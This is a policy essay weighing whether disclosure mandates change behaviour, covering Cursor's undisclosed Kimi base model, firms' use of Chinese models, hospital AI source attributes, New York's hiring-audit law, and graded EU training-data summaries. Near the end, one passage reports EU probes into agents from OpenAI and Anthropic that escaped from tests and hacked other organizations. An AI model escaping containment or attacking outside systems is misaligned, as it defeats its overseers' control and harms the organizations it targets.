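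A test on Cursor would come closer to measuring choice, because a programmer who dislikes one model can select another. Cursor's maker could show half of its users "Composer 2" and the other half "Composer 2, built on Kimi", then compare how many in each group switched models and how many were still using a different one a month later. Developers who choose models by name on OpenRouter are not a good substitute for these users, since many are picking a model to build a product on and have time to test it first.

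## Would deployers change the models they build on?

A naming law would make it public that many companies' products run on a Chinese model. Users, journalists and members of Congress have already revealed this about a few companies. Those companies publicly defended their choices or promised to be more open, but none announced that it would drop the model.

### Cursor named its base model and kept it

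On March 19, 2026, Anysphere launched Composer 2 as its own model for programmers who use Cursor. In the announcement, Anysphere promised "frontier-level coding intelligence" but did not mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5.

A user known as Fynn found out within hours, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Fynn sent Cursor's internet traffic through a program that displays each request, and saw a model identifier containing the text "kimi-k2p5". The post about it drew 2.6 million views. (The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits employees of Moonshot, Kimi's developer, with the discovery.)

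Lee Robinson, an Anysphere executive, soon confirmed the connection. Aman Sanger, one of the founders, called it "a miss" not to have named Kimi and promised to do better with the next model. The company quickly blocked the method Fynn had used, which had not worked on the previous Composer model. Customers therefore learned about Kimi partly because of a technical slip. If the law had required Anysphere to name the base model, disclosure would not have depended on such a slip.

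Exposure changed what Anysphere said about its model, but the company still built the next version, Composer 2.5, on the same Kimi K2.5. The base was public knowledge by then. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes a paper in which the company explained how it had trained Composer 2 from Kimi's published parameters.

Keeping Kimi made commercial sense. Anysphere charged $0.50 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sent to Composer 2, while Anthropic charged $5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Composer 2 also scored slightly higher than Opus on Anysphere's own coding test. VentureBeat argues that no Western open-weight model was then a good substitute for Kimi. OpenAI's largest open-weight model, for example, used 5.1 billion parameters to process each token, compared with Kimi's 32 billion. Robinson said that about a quarter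 of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Anysphere's own training. Anysphere would have had to repeat much of that training on a new base.

The Decoder thinks Anysphere didn't name Kimi mainly because that would have meant admitting it couldn't build a leading model by itself. VentureBeat suggests that Kimi's Chinese origin was also a problem. If The Decoder is right, naming an American base model would have been almost as embarrassing, so a naming law might push some companies to train their own models rather than switch to American ones, though few could afford to.

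The episode did no obvious damage to the company's value. Investors had valued it at $29.3 billion before the launch, and in April SpaceX obtained the right to buy it for $60 billion. That price reflects much more than one model, and it doesn't show whether any customers left. But it suggests that a very well-informed buyer didn't consider the Kimi connection a serious problem.

SpaceX has since completed the purchase and, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (2026), renamed the tool. Anysphere had already begun training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware. If the tool stops using Kimi, the simplest explanation will be that SpaceX makes its own Grok models, rather than that a user embarrassed Anysphere in March.

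### Some licenses already require a name

Moonshot's license lets anyone use Kimi K2.5 commercially, but a product that uses the model, or anything derived from it, must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. Anysphere had announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month. On its face, the license required Cursor to display Kimi's name.

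Moonshot said it was proud to have provided the foundation for Composer 2, and that Anysphere had used Kimi through an authorized commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models. The terms of that partnership may have differed from the public license, since a copyright owner can waive a condition for a business partner.

The clause is stricter than China's naming rule in that it covers derived models, so a company can't escape it by retraining Kimi and choosing a new name. But a Cursor user who wants to know which model it runs on can't enforce the license. Only Moonshot can, and it may care more about keeping a large customer than about informing that customer's users.

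Meta's license for Llama 3.1 has no size threshold for its naming requirements. Anyone who offers a product containing the model must display "Built with Llama", and anyone who uses it to train another model and releases the result must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. However, the notice can go in the product's documentation, where few users will see it. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 license, which requires people who redistribute a model to keep its legal notices. It does not require a service that merely runs the model to tell its customers anything, so Airbnb would not have to tell its guests about the model.

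These differences could influence which model a company picks. A large company that wants to use a cheap Chinese model without naming it has a reason to prefer Qwen to Kimi. A law that covered every model would remove that reason, while one that covered only Chinese models, as in the administration's plan, would give companies a similar reason to choose American models.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Thomson Reuters under questioning

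Airbnb's use of Qwen has been public for more than a year. In October 2025 its chief executive, Brian Chesky, told reporters that the company relied on Qwen a lot because it was good, fast and cheap. The letter from the two House chairmen followed in 2026. Airbnb was still using Qwen that November, when Reuters asked about the administration's plan.

However, Airbnb had gone from praising Qwen to playing it down, which suggests that it felt pressure. AsiaOne quotes the company as saying that it used "only a limited number of China-origin models". Airbnb added that running them only through approved American providers kept data separate and protected. It may also have moved some work to American models without saying so, but outsiders have no usage figures from 2025 to check this against.

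Thomson Reuters is a harder test of whether a company can disclose that it uses a Chinese model and keep using it, because its customers are more likely than travelers to ask what a product runs on. It sells legal research and news to law firms, governments and other organizations. Its spokesperson said the company had retrained Qwen to meet its standards for "safety, accuracy and neutrality" and ran it entirely on its own infrastructure. DoorDash did not respond to Reuters. It uses Kimi in an internal system, so its customers would not see a label.

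Airbnb and Thomson Reuters addressed concerns about where data goes while continuing to use the model. Other companies might do the same under a naming law. A firm that sends customers' messages to a server in China could move the same model to an American host before it had to publish anything, then list the host next to the model's name. Officials who wanted fewer companies to use Chinese models would consider this a failure, but customers worried about their privacy would be better off.

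These cases probably understate the effect of a mandate. Both Chesky and DoorDash's co-founder talked openly about using Chinese models, so they presumably didn't expect much trouble. A company that feared trouble might have avoided Chinese models from the start, or replaced one quietly, and nobody would have written about it. A naming law would also be most likely to influence these cautious companies.

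According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), House chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar found in a November report that companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and good enough. The chairmen warned that removing the models later would take years. Going beyond publicity, they recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models as alternatives.

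That recommendation would make disclosure matter much more to the companies it covered. A software firm bidding for a federal contract would have to find out which models its suppliers used, and could lose the contract if any of them used the wrong one. American banks faced similar pressure over their lending records when they wanted to merge. The other half of the recommendation also matters, because a company is more likely to switch if a good American model is available.

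### Developers who see the names still choose Chinese models

Chinese models led OpenRouter's October ranking even though developers there see every model's name before choosing one. A law requiring disclosure of which model they are using would give these developers no new information.

The ranking is weaker evidence about companies in general. It counts tokens, so a few customers running cheap models on huge jobs can outweigh thousands of smaller ones. It also includes companies outside the US and leaves out what many large firms buy directly from a developer or cloud provider. Most importantly, a company's developers see the model's name when they choose it on OpenRouter, but the company's customers usually don't. The ranking therefore shows what deployers choose when their customers may not know the model, and a mandate would change what those customers know.

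Some deployers would themselves learn something from a mandate. A bank that buys a finished product for its call center may not know which model the vendor uses, or that the vendor switched models last month. With that information, the bank could ask for different terms in its next contract. An engineer who picks Kimi from a menu already knows which model they are using.

### How many customers would have to leave

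A hypothetical company has $100 million in annual revenue and loses 50 cents of profit for every dollar of lost sales. It saves $2 million a year by using a Chinese model instead of an equally good American one. If it has to name the model, some customers may leave. Ignoring the one-time cost of switching, the company should change models only if naming the Chinese one would reduce its annual sales by more than $4 million, or 4 percent.

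In general, if *S* is the annual saving, *R* the revenue and *m* the profit margin, the break-even share of lost sales is *S*/(*mR*).

Suppose 20 percent of customers see the notice and half of those understand it. Of those who understand it, 30 percent mind, and half of those who mind have a suitable alternative. Then 1.5 percent of customers leave. If they spend as much as the average customer, the company loses $750,000 in profit and still comes out $1.25 million ahead by keeping the Chinese model. Even if half of all customers saw the notice, only 3.75 percent would leave, and the company would still make more by keeping the model.

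One large client could be enough to make a deployer switch models. If a hospital chain that accounts for 5 percent of sales refuses to use a Chinese model, the deployer would lose $2.5 million in profit, more than the model saves.

The size of the saving makes a great difference.

| Annual saving from the Chinese model | Sales the company must lose before switching pays | Do the 1.5% who leave suffice? | Does one client worth 5% suffice? |
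|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 0.4% | Yes | Yes |
| $2 million | 4% | No | Yes |
| $20 million | 40% | No | No |

All these figures are invented, but the first row resembles Airbnb, a travel company that uses AI for a small part of its business, and the last row resembles Cursor, a coding tool for which running models is one of the largest costs. Airbnb should therefore be more likely than Cursor to change models in response to disclosure.

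The company could also run an American model for the hospital chain alone, which would be cheaper than switching completely. If the chain accounts for 5 percent of the AI use, this would cost $100,000 a year and protect $2.5 million in profit. A large client can therefore get a different model while smaller customers stay on the Chinese one. The company is more likely to switch for everyone if running two models is expensive, or if the client refuses to buy from any company that uses a Chinese model, as some government buyers might.

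Managers can act before any client leaves. If they think there is an even chance that naming the model will lose them a client worth 10 percent of sales, the expected loss is the same $2.5 million, and it makes sense to switch before the page is published. If they later find that no client cares, the same calculation favors switching back.

### What hospitals were owed from 2025

US health-software rules are the closest thing to a real test of how provenance disclosure affects large, careful buyers. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software hospitals use to keep patient records. A 2024 rule required developers of certified software to make 31 "source attributes" available for the predictive tools they supplied, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, from the start of January 2025.

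According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes covered who built and paid for a tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. HIMSS, a health-technology association, adds in its *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) that developers had to describe unsuitable uses of the tool. They had to write in plain language but could put the information behind a link.

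ONC expected this to change which tools hospitals used. It estimated that better choices of sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. In December 2025, however, it proposed to scrap the requirement. In its Federal Register (2025) notice, ONC said it had found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever opened one of the attributes, or that the rule had led hospitals to remove a deficient tool or test one on their own patients. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable.

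ONC's evidence was thin, so this is weaker support for Ben-Shahar and Schneider than it sounds. The attributes had been available for less than a year, and hospitals had little reason to publish how they used them. ONC cited a letter from the EHR Association, which represents health-record software companies, for its claim that most clinicians lacked the time or background to use the attributes. Those companies had to produce the attributes, and the association sent the letter in April 2025, less than four months after that duty began.

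ONC could probably have obtained better evidence. In the same notice, it cites developers' usage figures for another feature, including 66 million medications that customers of the software company Epic had checked against outside records, but it gives no such count for the attributes. The president had also ordered agencies to remove barriers to AI, which gave ONC a reason to repeal the rule whatever the evidence showed.

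California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opposed the repeal in a February 2026 letter from the California Department of Justice (2026). His office had been investigating bias in hospital software since 2022. Many hospitals told investigators that they relied on vendors' assurances that tools were ethical and unbiased. They also said vendors often kept important details secret. Bonta also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90 percent of the more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important.

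Neither source shows that hospitals used the attributes. The investigation began well before the attributes existed, and people who join a coalition for responsible AI are unusually likely to value transparency. Bonta reports that 36 health systems have adopted the coalition's own version of the disclosure, known as a model card. This is slightly better evidence because it shows that the systems were willing to try a card, but it doesn't show that the cards led them to choose different tools.

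Bonta's strongest argument is that federal law already requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use information such as race, sex or age. Hospitals usually have to learn this from the vendor, so their lawyers, unlike their nurses, have a reason to read the attributes.

Hospitals also have some ability to act on what they read. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey, from before the rule. About 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models, and most of those hospitals got them from the company that supplied their health record system. Of the hospitals using models, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44 percent had tested them for bias. So a large share of hospitals had people who could use technical information, but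 many others were using models they had not tested themselves.

A test can also lead a developer to change its model without any disclosure law. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported that Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals were using, missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic overhauled the model the following year. The researchers had measured how well the model worked on real patients, which is more useful to a hospital than knowing who paid for it.

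ONC finalized the repeal on October 26, 2026. It had proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification requirements but removed 14, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still removed the source attributes, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on the issue wanted to keep them. ONC said, among other reasons, that clinicians rarely opened the information during care and that compliance costs discouraged investment. Some commenters had pointed out that the information was intended for the people who buy and oversee a hospital's software, not for clinicians at the bedside.

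ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that developers will now have more time for hospitals' specific needs. The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that ONC expects the whole package to save $1.55 billion. That figure includes the other requirements ONC removed or revised, so it doesn't show how much the attributes themselves cost.

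ONC is probably right that few clinicians read the attributes while treating patients. But a purchasing committee may still have read them once, before the hospital turned a tool on, and that single reading could have affected thousands of patients. The repeal takes effect on December 28, and hospitals that valued the information can still demand it in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. If few do so in 2027, ONC's case will look much stronger.

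### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

A mandate can also fail because companies publish nothing. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use software to score or rank job applicants. Each year, an independent auditor must compare how the software treats applicants of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software.

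In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found audit results from only 18 employers (fewer than 5 percent) and notices to applicants from 13.

Nobody can tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. The law applies only when a tool "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring algorithm, may use one but believe that its recruiters make the real decisions, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and co-authors call this situation "null compliance".

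The city did little to find out which explanation was right. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city agency responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The auditors also called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, and operators misdirected 75 percent of their calls.

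An applicant who finds no audit can't conclude anything about the employer, so employers feel no pressure to use a fairer tool. A model-naming law could have the same problem, especially if it covered only Chinese models. A company with no disclosure on its website might use only American models, or it might have decided that it had retrained Qwen so heavily that the result was no longer Chinese. A Thomson Reuters customer couldn't tell which was true.

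Lawmakers could avoid much of this by requiring every company above a certain size to post a page, even if only to state that it uses no models the law covers. A missing page would then be an obvious violation, and a company that wanted to hide its use of a retrained Qwen model would have to publish a false statement instead of staying silent.

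## Do training-data statements tell readers anything they can use?

New York employers could leave job applicants guessing by publishing nothing. AI developers can't withhold information about their training data as easily, because California and the European Union require them to publish a summary of it. The largest developers have published dozens of these summaries. A novelist can't tell from them whether a developer trained on her novel, but parts of them are useful to other readers.

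### What the two laws require

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets online (California Legislature, *Civil Code section 3111*). The requirement covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use. The summary must address twelve points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough amount of data, whether any of it is under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether it includes personal information, and when the developer collected and first used it.

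Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. It makes no exception for open-weight models. Developers must use a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

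| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Developer's choice | Official six-page template |
| Amount of data | A general range | One of three broad ranges for text, images, audio and video |
| Websites used | Covered only by "sources or owners" | Names of the top 10 percent of scraped domains, by amount of content |
| Models covered | Released since 2022 | New models since August 2025, older ones by August 2027 |
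| Maximum penalty | None in the law itself | 3 percent of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California bill was once stricter, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A committee argued that Californians couldn't make informed purchases without knowing what data went into AI products. Industry groups objected that the bill used vague terms and threatened trade secrets. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and let developers give the amount of data as a range.

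Two parts of the European template come close to a model-naming rule. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become the legal provider of the result must name the original model and describe the data it added. The Polish project SpeakLeash, for instance, described its Bielik model as a fine-tuned version of Mistral. Anysphere would have to name Kimi when offering Composer 2 in the EU if it had changed Kimi enough to count as Composer 2's provider. Developers must also name any models on the market whose output they trained on, which would make distillation public.

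### What OpenAI and Anthropic filed in California

Many developers seem to have waited for the largest companies to publish before writing their own California summaries. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects them to base their approach on what OpenAI and Anthropic posted. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. Anthropic's is longer, and Johnston compared it with the law's requirements in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*

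| Required information | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and synthetic data | Public web data, purchased data, labeling services, users who opted in and its own data |
| Amount of data | Trillions of tokens | Billions of tokens |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | It may | It may, if public or purchased data does |
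| When collected | Since about 2018, and continuing | Varies by model |
| When first used | 2021 | No date |

The law requires developers to disclose whether their datasets include copyrighted material. OpenAI wrote that it uses "data that may be protected by copyright", and Anthropic that its data "may include material covered by third-party intellectual property rights". Readers could have guessed more than "may", because copyright protects a text from the moment somebody writes it, and any model trained on a large part of the web has almost certainly used copyrighted text.

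Anthropic's "billions of tokens" is no more helpful. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Johnston thinks Anthropic's figure is much too low. Anthropic also referred readers to each model's documentation for the dates when it collected public data, but Johnston found none in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7.

Johnston's most serious complaint is that Anthropic's summary doesn't specifically mention the pirated books the company downloaded. Litigation had revealed the downloads, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. The omission would matter under AB 2013 only if Anthropic used those books to train a system the law covers. Either way, an author would have learned far more from the court case than from the summary.

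Anthropic's statement may still be the best of the group. Johnston found it more detailed than OpenAI's, as did Shen and colleagues. Google posted one brief statement for products ranging from Search to Gemini. A consumer comparing OpenAI's statement with Anthropic's would find few facts to help them choose, though the judge in xAI's suit against California doubted that such statements would be useless to every consumer.

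### How researchers grade the European summaries

The European template leaves developers less room to be vague. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) grades the summaries developers write with it. The paper splits the template into 242 questions, such as whether a developer that fine-tuned an existing model names that model. An answer earns 1 point if it is sufficient, half a point if it is partly sufficient, and nothing otherwise.

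The researchers then multiply each score by a weight from 1 to 25, based on the question's importance. Suppose a section has two questions, the first with a weight of 25 and the second with a weight of 1. A developer that answers only the first gets 25 of 26 points, or 96 percent, while one that answers only the second gets 4 percent.

Each summary receives two grades. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness measures whether readers can easily find, navigate and understand it. The minimum score is 95 percent for an A+, 60 percent for a C+, 50 percent for a C and 40 percent for a D+. Anything below 25 percent is an F.

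These grades are good at exposing missing answers, but they don't show whether anybody can act on the answers given. Blankvoort and colleagues chose the weights and judged usefulness themselves, without asking copyright holders to try the summaries. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group that publishes the grades, assumes a developer's answers are correct unless the summary contradicts itself, according to its *Methodology*.

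In January 2026 the researchers found only five summaries, one of which Microsoft had not labeled as a summary under the AI Act. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published none. The count rose to 39 by August 7 and 80 by early December. The later grades in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* show a wide gap between small open developers and the largest companies.

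| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| SpeakLeash | Bielik v3 | B+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
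| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Small teams wrote the training-data summaries that got the best grades. This is evidence against Perault's argument that detailed mandates hurt small companies most, at least for these summaries. But many of these teams build models partly to show that AI development can be open, and they have fewer secrets and probably fewer lawsuits to worry about. A startup that depends on a secret dataset might find the template much harder to fill in.

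A summary can also get a good grade because there is little to report. Bria AI trained its Bria 3.2 image model only on licensed data, for which the template requires little detail, and its summary received a B+ and an A in January. Knowing that the data was licensed could help a design company worried about copyright disputes choose a model, but Bria has good reason to advertise this without a mandate.

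### Enforcement or new releases?

The AI Act's duty to publish began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, suspected that the largest developers were taking advantage of this gap. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggested that each company was waiting for another to go first, and that they might not want to admit that they all rely on much the same public data.

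The dates on OpenAI's training-data summaries suggest that it published them because enforcement was about to begin. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29 and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, just before fines became possible. ChatGPT users had been using GPT-5.2 since December, and new information about the model can hardly explain why OpenAI waited more than seven months and then published the summary that week.

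New releases probably explain more of the growth since August. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra September 2, the day before it put the model on the EU market. The threat of fines may still contribute, because it gives developers a reason to prepare a summary before each launch.

Some of the growth reflects neither. The 16 summaries awaiting grades in December include nine for Phi models that Microsoft had released before August 2025, so it had until August 2027 to document them. The count also depends on finding the summaries. In its August report, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab said the documents were very difficult to find. OpenAI, for instance, had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

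The number of models without a summary also grew, from 20 in August to 46 in December. The share of models on the lab's lists with a summary went from about 66 percent to 63 percent, so the doubling in published summaries doesn't mean that compliance improved. Of the 46 models without a summary in December, 14 were Google's, six were Anthropic's and four were OpenAI's.

A missing summary is not always a violation. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built Sol from Luna and the changes were too small to make Sol a separate model, one summary could cover both. The AI Accountability Lab calls its list preliminary, and the AI Office may reach different conclusions.

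In August the lab had found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. Neither Alibaba nor Moonshot appears on the December lists, even among the developers with missing summaries, so a company deciding whether to build on Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi would find no summary there.

### What a reader learns about GPT-6 Astra

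OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is much more specific than the company's California filing. OpenAI discloses that it trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It names its web crawler, GPTBot, and three of its own models whose output it used as training data. It also discloses that it trained on output from other companies' models, but does not name them.

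Several readers could use parts of this:

- A website owner can block GPTBot, which OpenAI says respects such instructions. (OpenAI had already published the crawler's name elsewhere.)
- A ChatGPT user can learn that OpenAI may train on their conversations and follow a link to the controls.
- A company choosing a model can confirm that OpenAI did not build GPT-6 Astra by fine-tuning an earlier one.

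The second item may matter most to ordinary people, since Zou found that users would pay to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations. But a user would probably check ChatGPT's settings before searching for a seven-page document about training data.

Publishers learn much less. The template requires developers to list the domains that supplied the most content. If a developer scraped a million sites, the top 10 percent would be 100,000 names, probably including many mid-sized publishers. OpenAI names no domains and lists only kinds of site, such as research repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". The Commission's notice says that the template requires the names, though it also describes the list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form", which OpenAI might cite in its defence.

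GPT-6 Astra's summary is typical in this respect. In August the AI Accountability Lab reported that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. For example, Anthropic's summaries did not show whether it had crawled Reddit, which had sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments.

OpenAI names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, a regularly updated collection of web pages, but doesn't say which versions it used. If it did, a publisher could check whether its pages were in those versions, though OpenAI might have filtered them out before training. The AI Accountability Lab found the same omission in most developers' summaries. Adding version numbers would take developers little effort and reveal almost nothing about how they clean or mix their data.

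A careful reader who compares OpenAI's two filings will find different start dates for data collection, but can't tell why from either document. In its California filing, OpenAI says it started collecting data in about 2018. In its European filing, it gives the collection period for crawled data as March 2013 to May 2026, although the company was founded only in 2015. Both answers could be accurate if someone else collected the older pages.

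### Three gaps between publishing and protecting anyone

Shen and colleagues explain why even an honest summary may achieve little. They describe a specification gap, an enforcement gap and an impact gap.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires companies to disclose. A novelist who wants to protect her copyright needs to be able to name her book and find out whether it was in the training data. Shen and colleagues call this membership access, and no law they reviewed requires it. People can learn from a general description of the data whether a developer used any personal information, but not whether it used theirs.

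Copyright holders can't rely on the European template to find out whether a developer trained on their work. The Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on content from a particular website. But developers can refuse, and an answer about a website may not show whether they used a particular book. The AI Office has also said it will not check individual works.

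A yes-or-no answer would also be hard to provide. A developer that searches for exact passages could miss a translation, a paraphrase or a copy with typing errors. A model can reproduce a passage word for word without having trained on it, by combining fragments from elsewhere. A law would need to define what counts as a match, or developers could choose a definition that lets them answer no.

California legislators have considered going further with *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025). As introduced, the bill would let copyright owners sue developers that failed to give them the required list of materials or notification, and claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025), an OpenAI representative told a legislative panel in December 2025 that the state should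 not make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. He pointed to the company's agreements with news organizations.

The enforcement gap is widest in California. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency, so Shen and colleagues expect the attorney general to use the state's general Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is harder than showing that a developer copied their work. Even then, they could only recover their losses or get an order to stop the violation.

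An honest statement may cost a developer far more than the penalty for a vague one. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equals 600,000 penalties of $2,500. A court might count many violations, but a developer's lawyer would still have good reason to prefer "may include" to a list of books. The EU's fines change this calculation because a company with €20 billion in yearly sales could owe up to €600 million for an inadequate summary.

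Even if companies publish detailed and accurate summaries, readers may not act on them. A complete account of a dataset would overload most users, so Shen and colleagues think laws should help journalists, researchers and nonprofits interpret it. They also point out that developers commonly train on as much of the internet as they can get. If every good model for writing news relies on copyrighted articles, a customer who objects has no good alternative.

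Intermediaries such as the Dublin group and Maynard are already reading the European summaries. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* collects them in a public dataset that lets readers compare developers. Maynard concluded that collecting them revealed more about the state of the regulation than about the models.

### Has a summary changed anyone's conduct?

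As of early December 2026, no summary was publicly known to have led to a lawsuit, a license or a change in a training dataset. This is only weak evidence that summaries don't work, because most are only months old and licensing talks usually happen in private. But the lawsuits so far have relied on other evidence, and one European case shows what publishers still lack.

Like Company, a publisher, sued Google in Hungary over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Advocate General Szpunar (2026), advising the Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. Partly for this reason, he considered the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible. He was willing to address how the chatbot used articles to answer questions,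 because it had presumably used Like Company's articles that way.

The court has yet to rule and doesn't have to follow this advice. A list of domains might have given Like Company the evidence it lacked, but it would not have guaranteed a win. The publisher's claim required an online use of a press publication, and Szpunar also thought that training a model was not such a use.

Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the four developers that had explicitly published summaries by January, but only the Swiss AI Initiative had replied by the time they wrote. It accepted their criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary. The exchange was about how to document the data, not which data to use. The summary for Apertus v1.5 kept its A+ for usefulness, but its transparency grade fell from A to B+.

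Regulators have reacted mainly to missing information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. The office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission contacted developers that had not published a summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

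These requests have legal force. A company that fails to answer can receive a second request and then a fine, and the Commission can order it to take specific measures. A summary can therefore matter even if the public never reads it, because a missing summary is an easy violation for officials to pursue. That could get more developers to fill in the form without making them license more books or drop disputed data.

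The Commission's most advanced cases concern the behavior of AI agents rather than training-data statements. It is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped from tests and hacked other organizations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The investigations could open in December or January.

Copyright rules may also change. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported that the Commission's consultation on copyright, which covered AI, closed on November 3. But even without a new law, the AI Office could make the summaries more useful by requiring OpenAI to replace its list of site types with the domain names the template already calls for. Publishers could then look themselves up. If some of them asked for a license,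 sued or blocked the crawler as a result, that would be the first evidence that a training-data summary had changed anyone's behavior.

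## Would publishing compute and energy figures change anything?

The EU makes developers record how much computing and electricity a model took, but unlike the training-data summaries, these records go to officials, not the public. Publishing the figures might change some choices. In one experiment, an energy label made people far more likely to pick a smaller model. In other industries, factories and listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent after they were required to report them publicly.

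### Three figures for three decisions

Regulators use training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, to decide which models need stricter rules because it is a rough guide to how capable a model is. Figures for the electricity a model uses per query could help a user or purchasing office pick the least wasteful model for a job. The amount a developer spends on compute matters mostly to investors and rivals, since deployers already see each model's price on their bills.

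By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Two process the token, and four calculate how to adjust the parameter.

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (about as much text as Meta used for Llama 3) therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines call this an architecture-based estimate. A developer can also make a hardware-based estimate from the chips it used and how long they ran.

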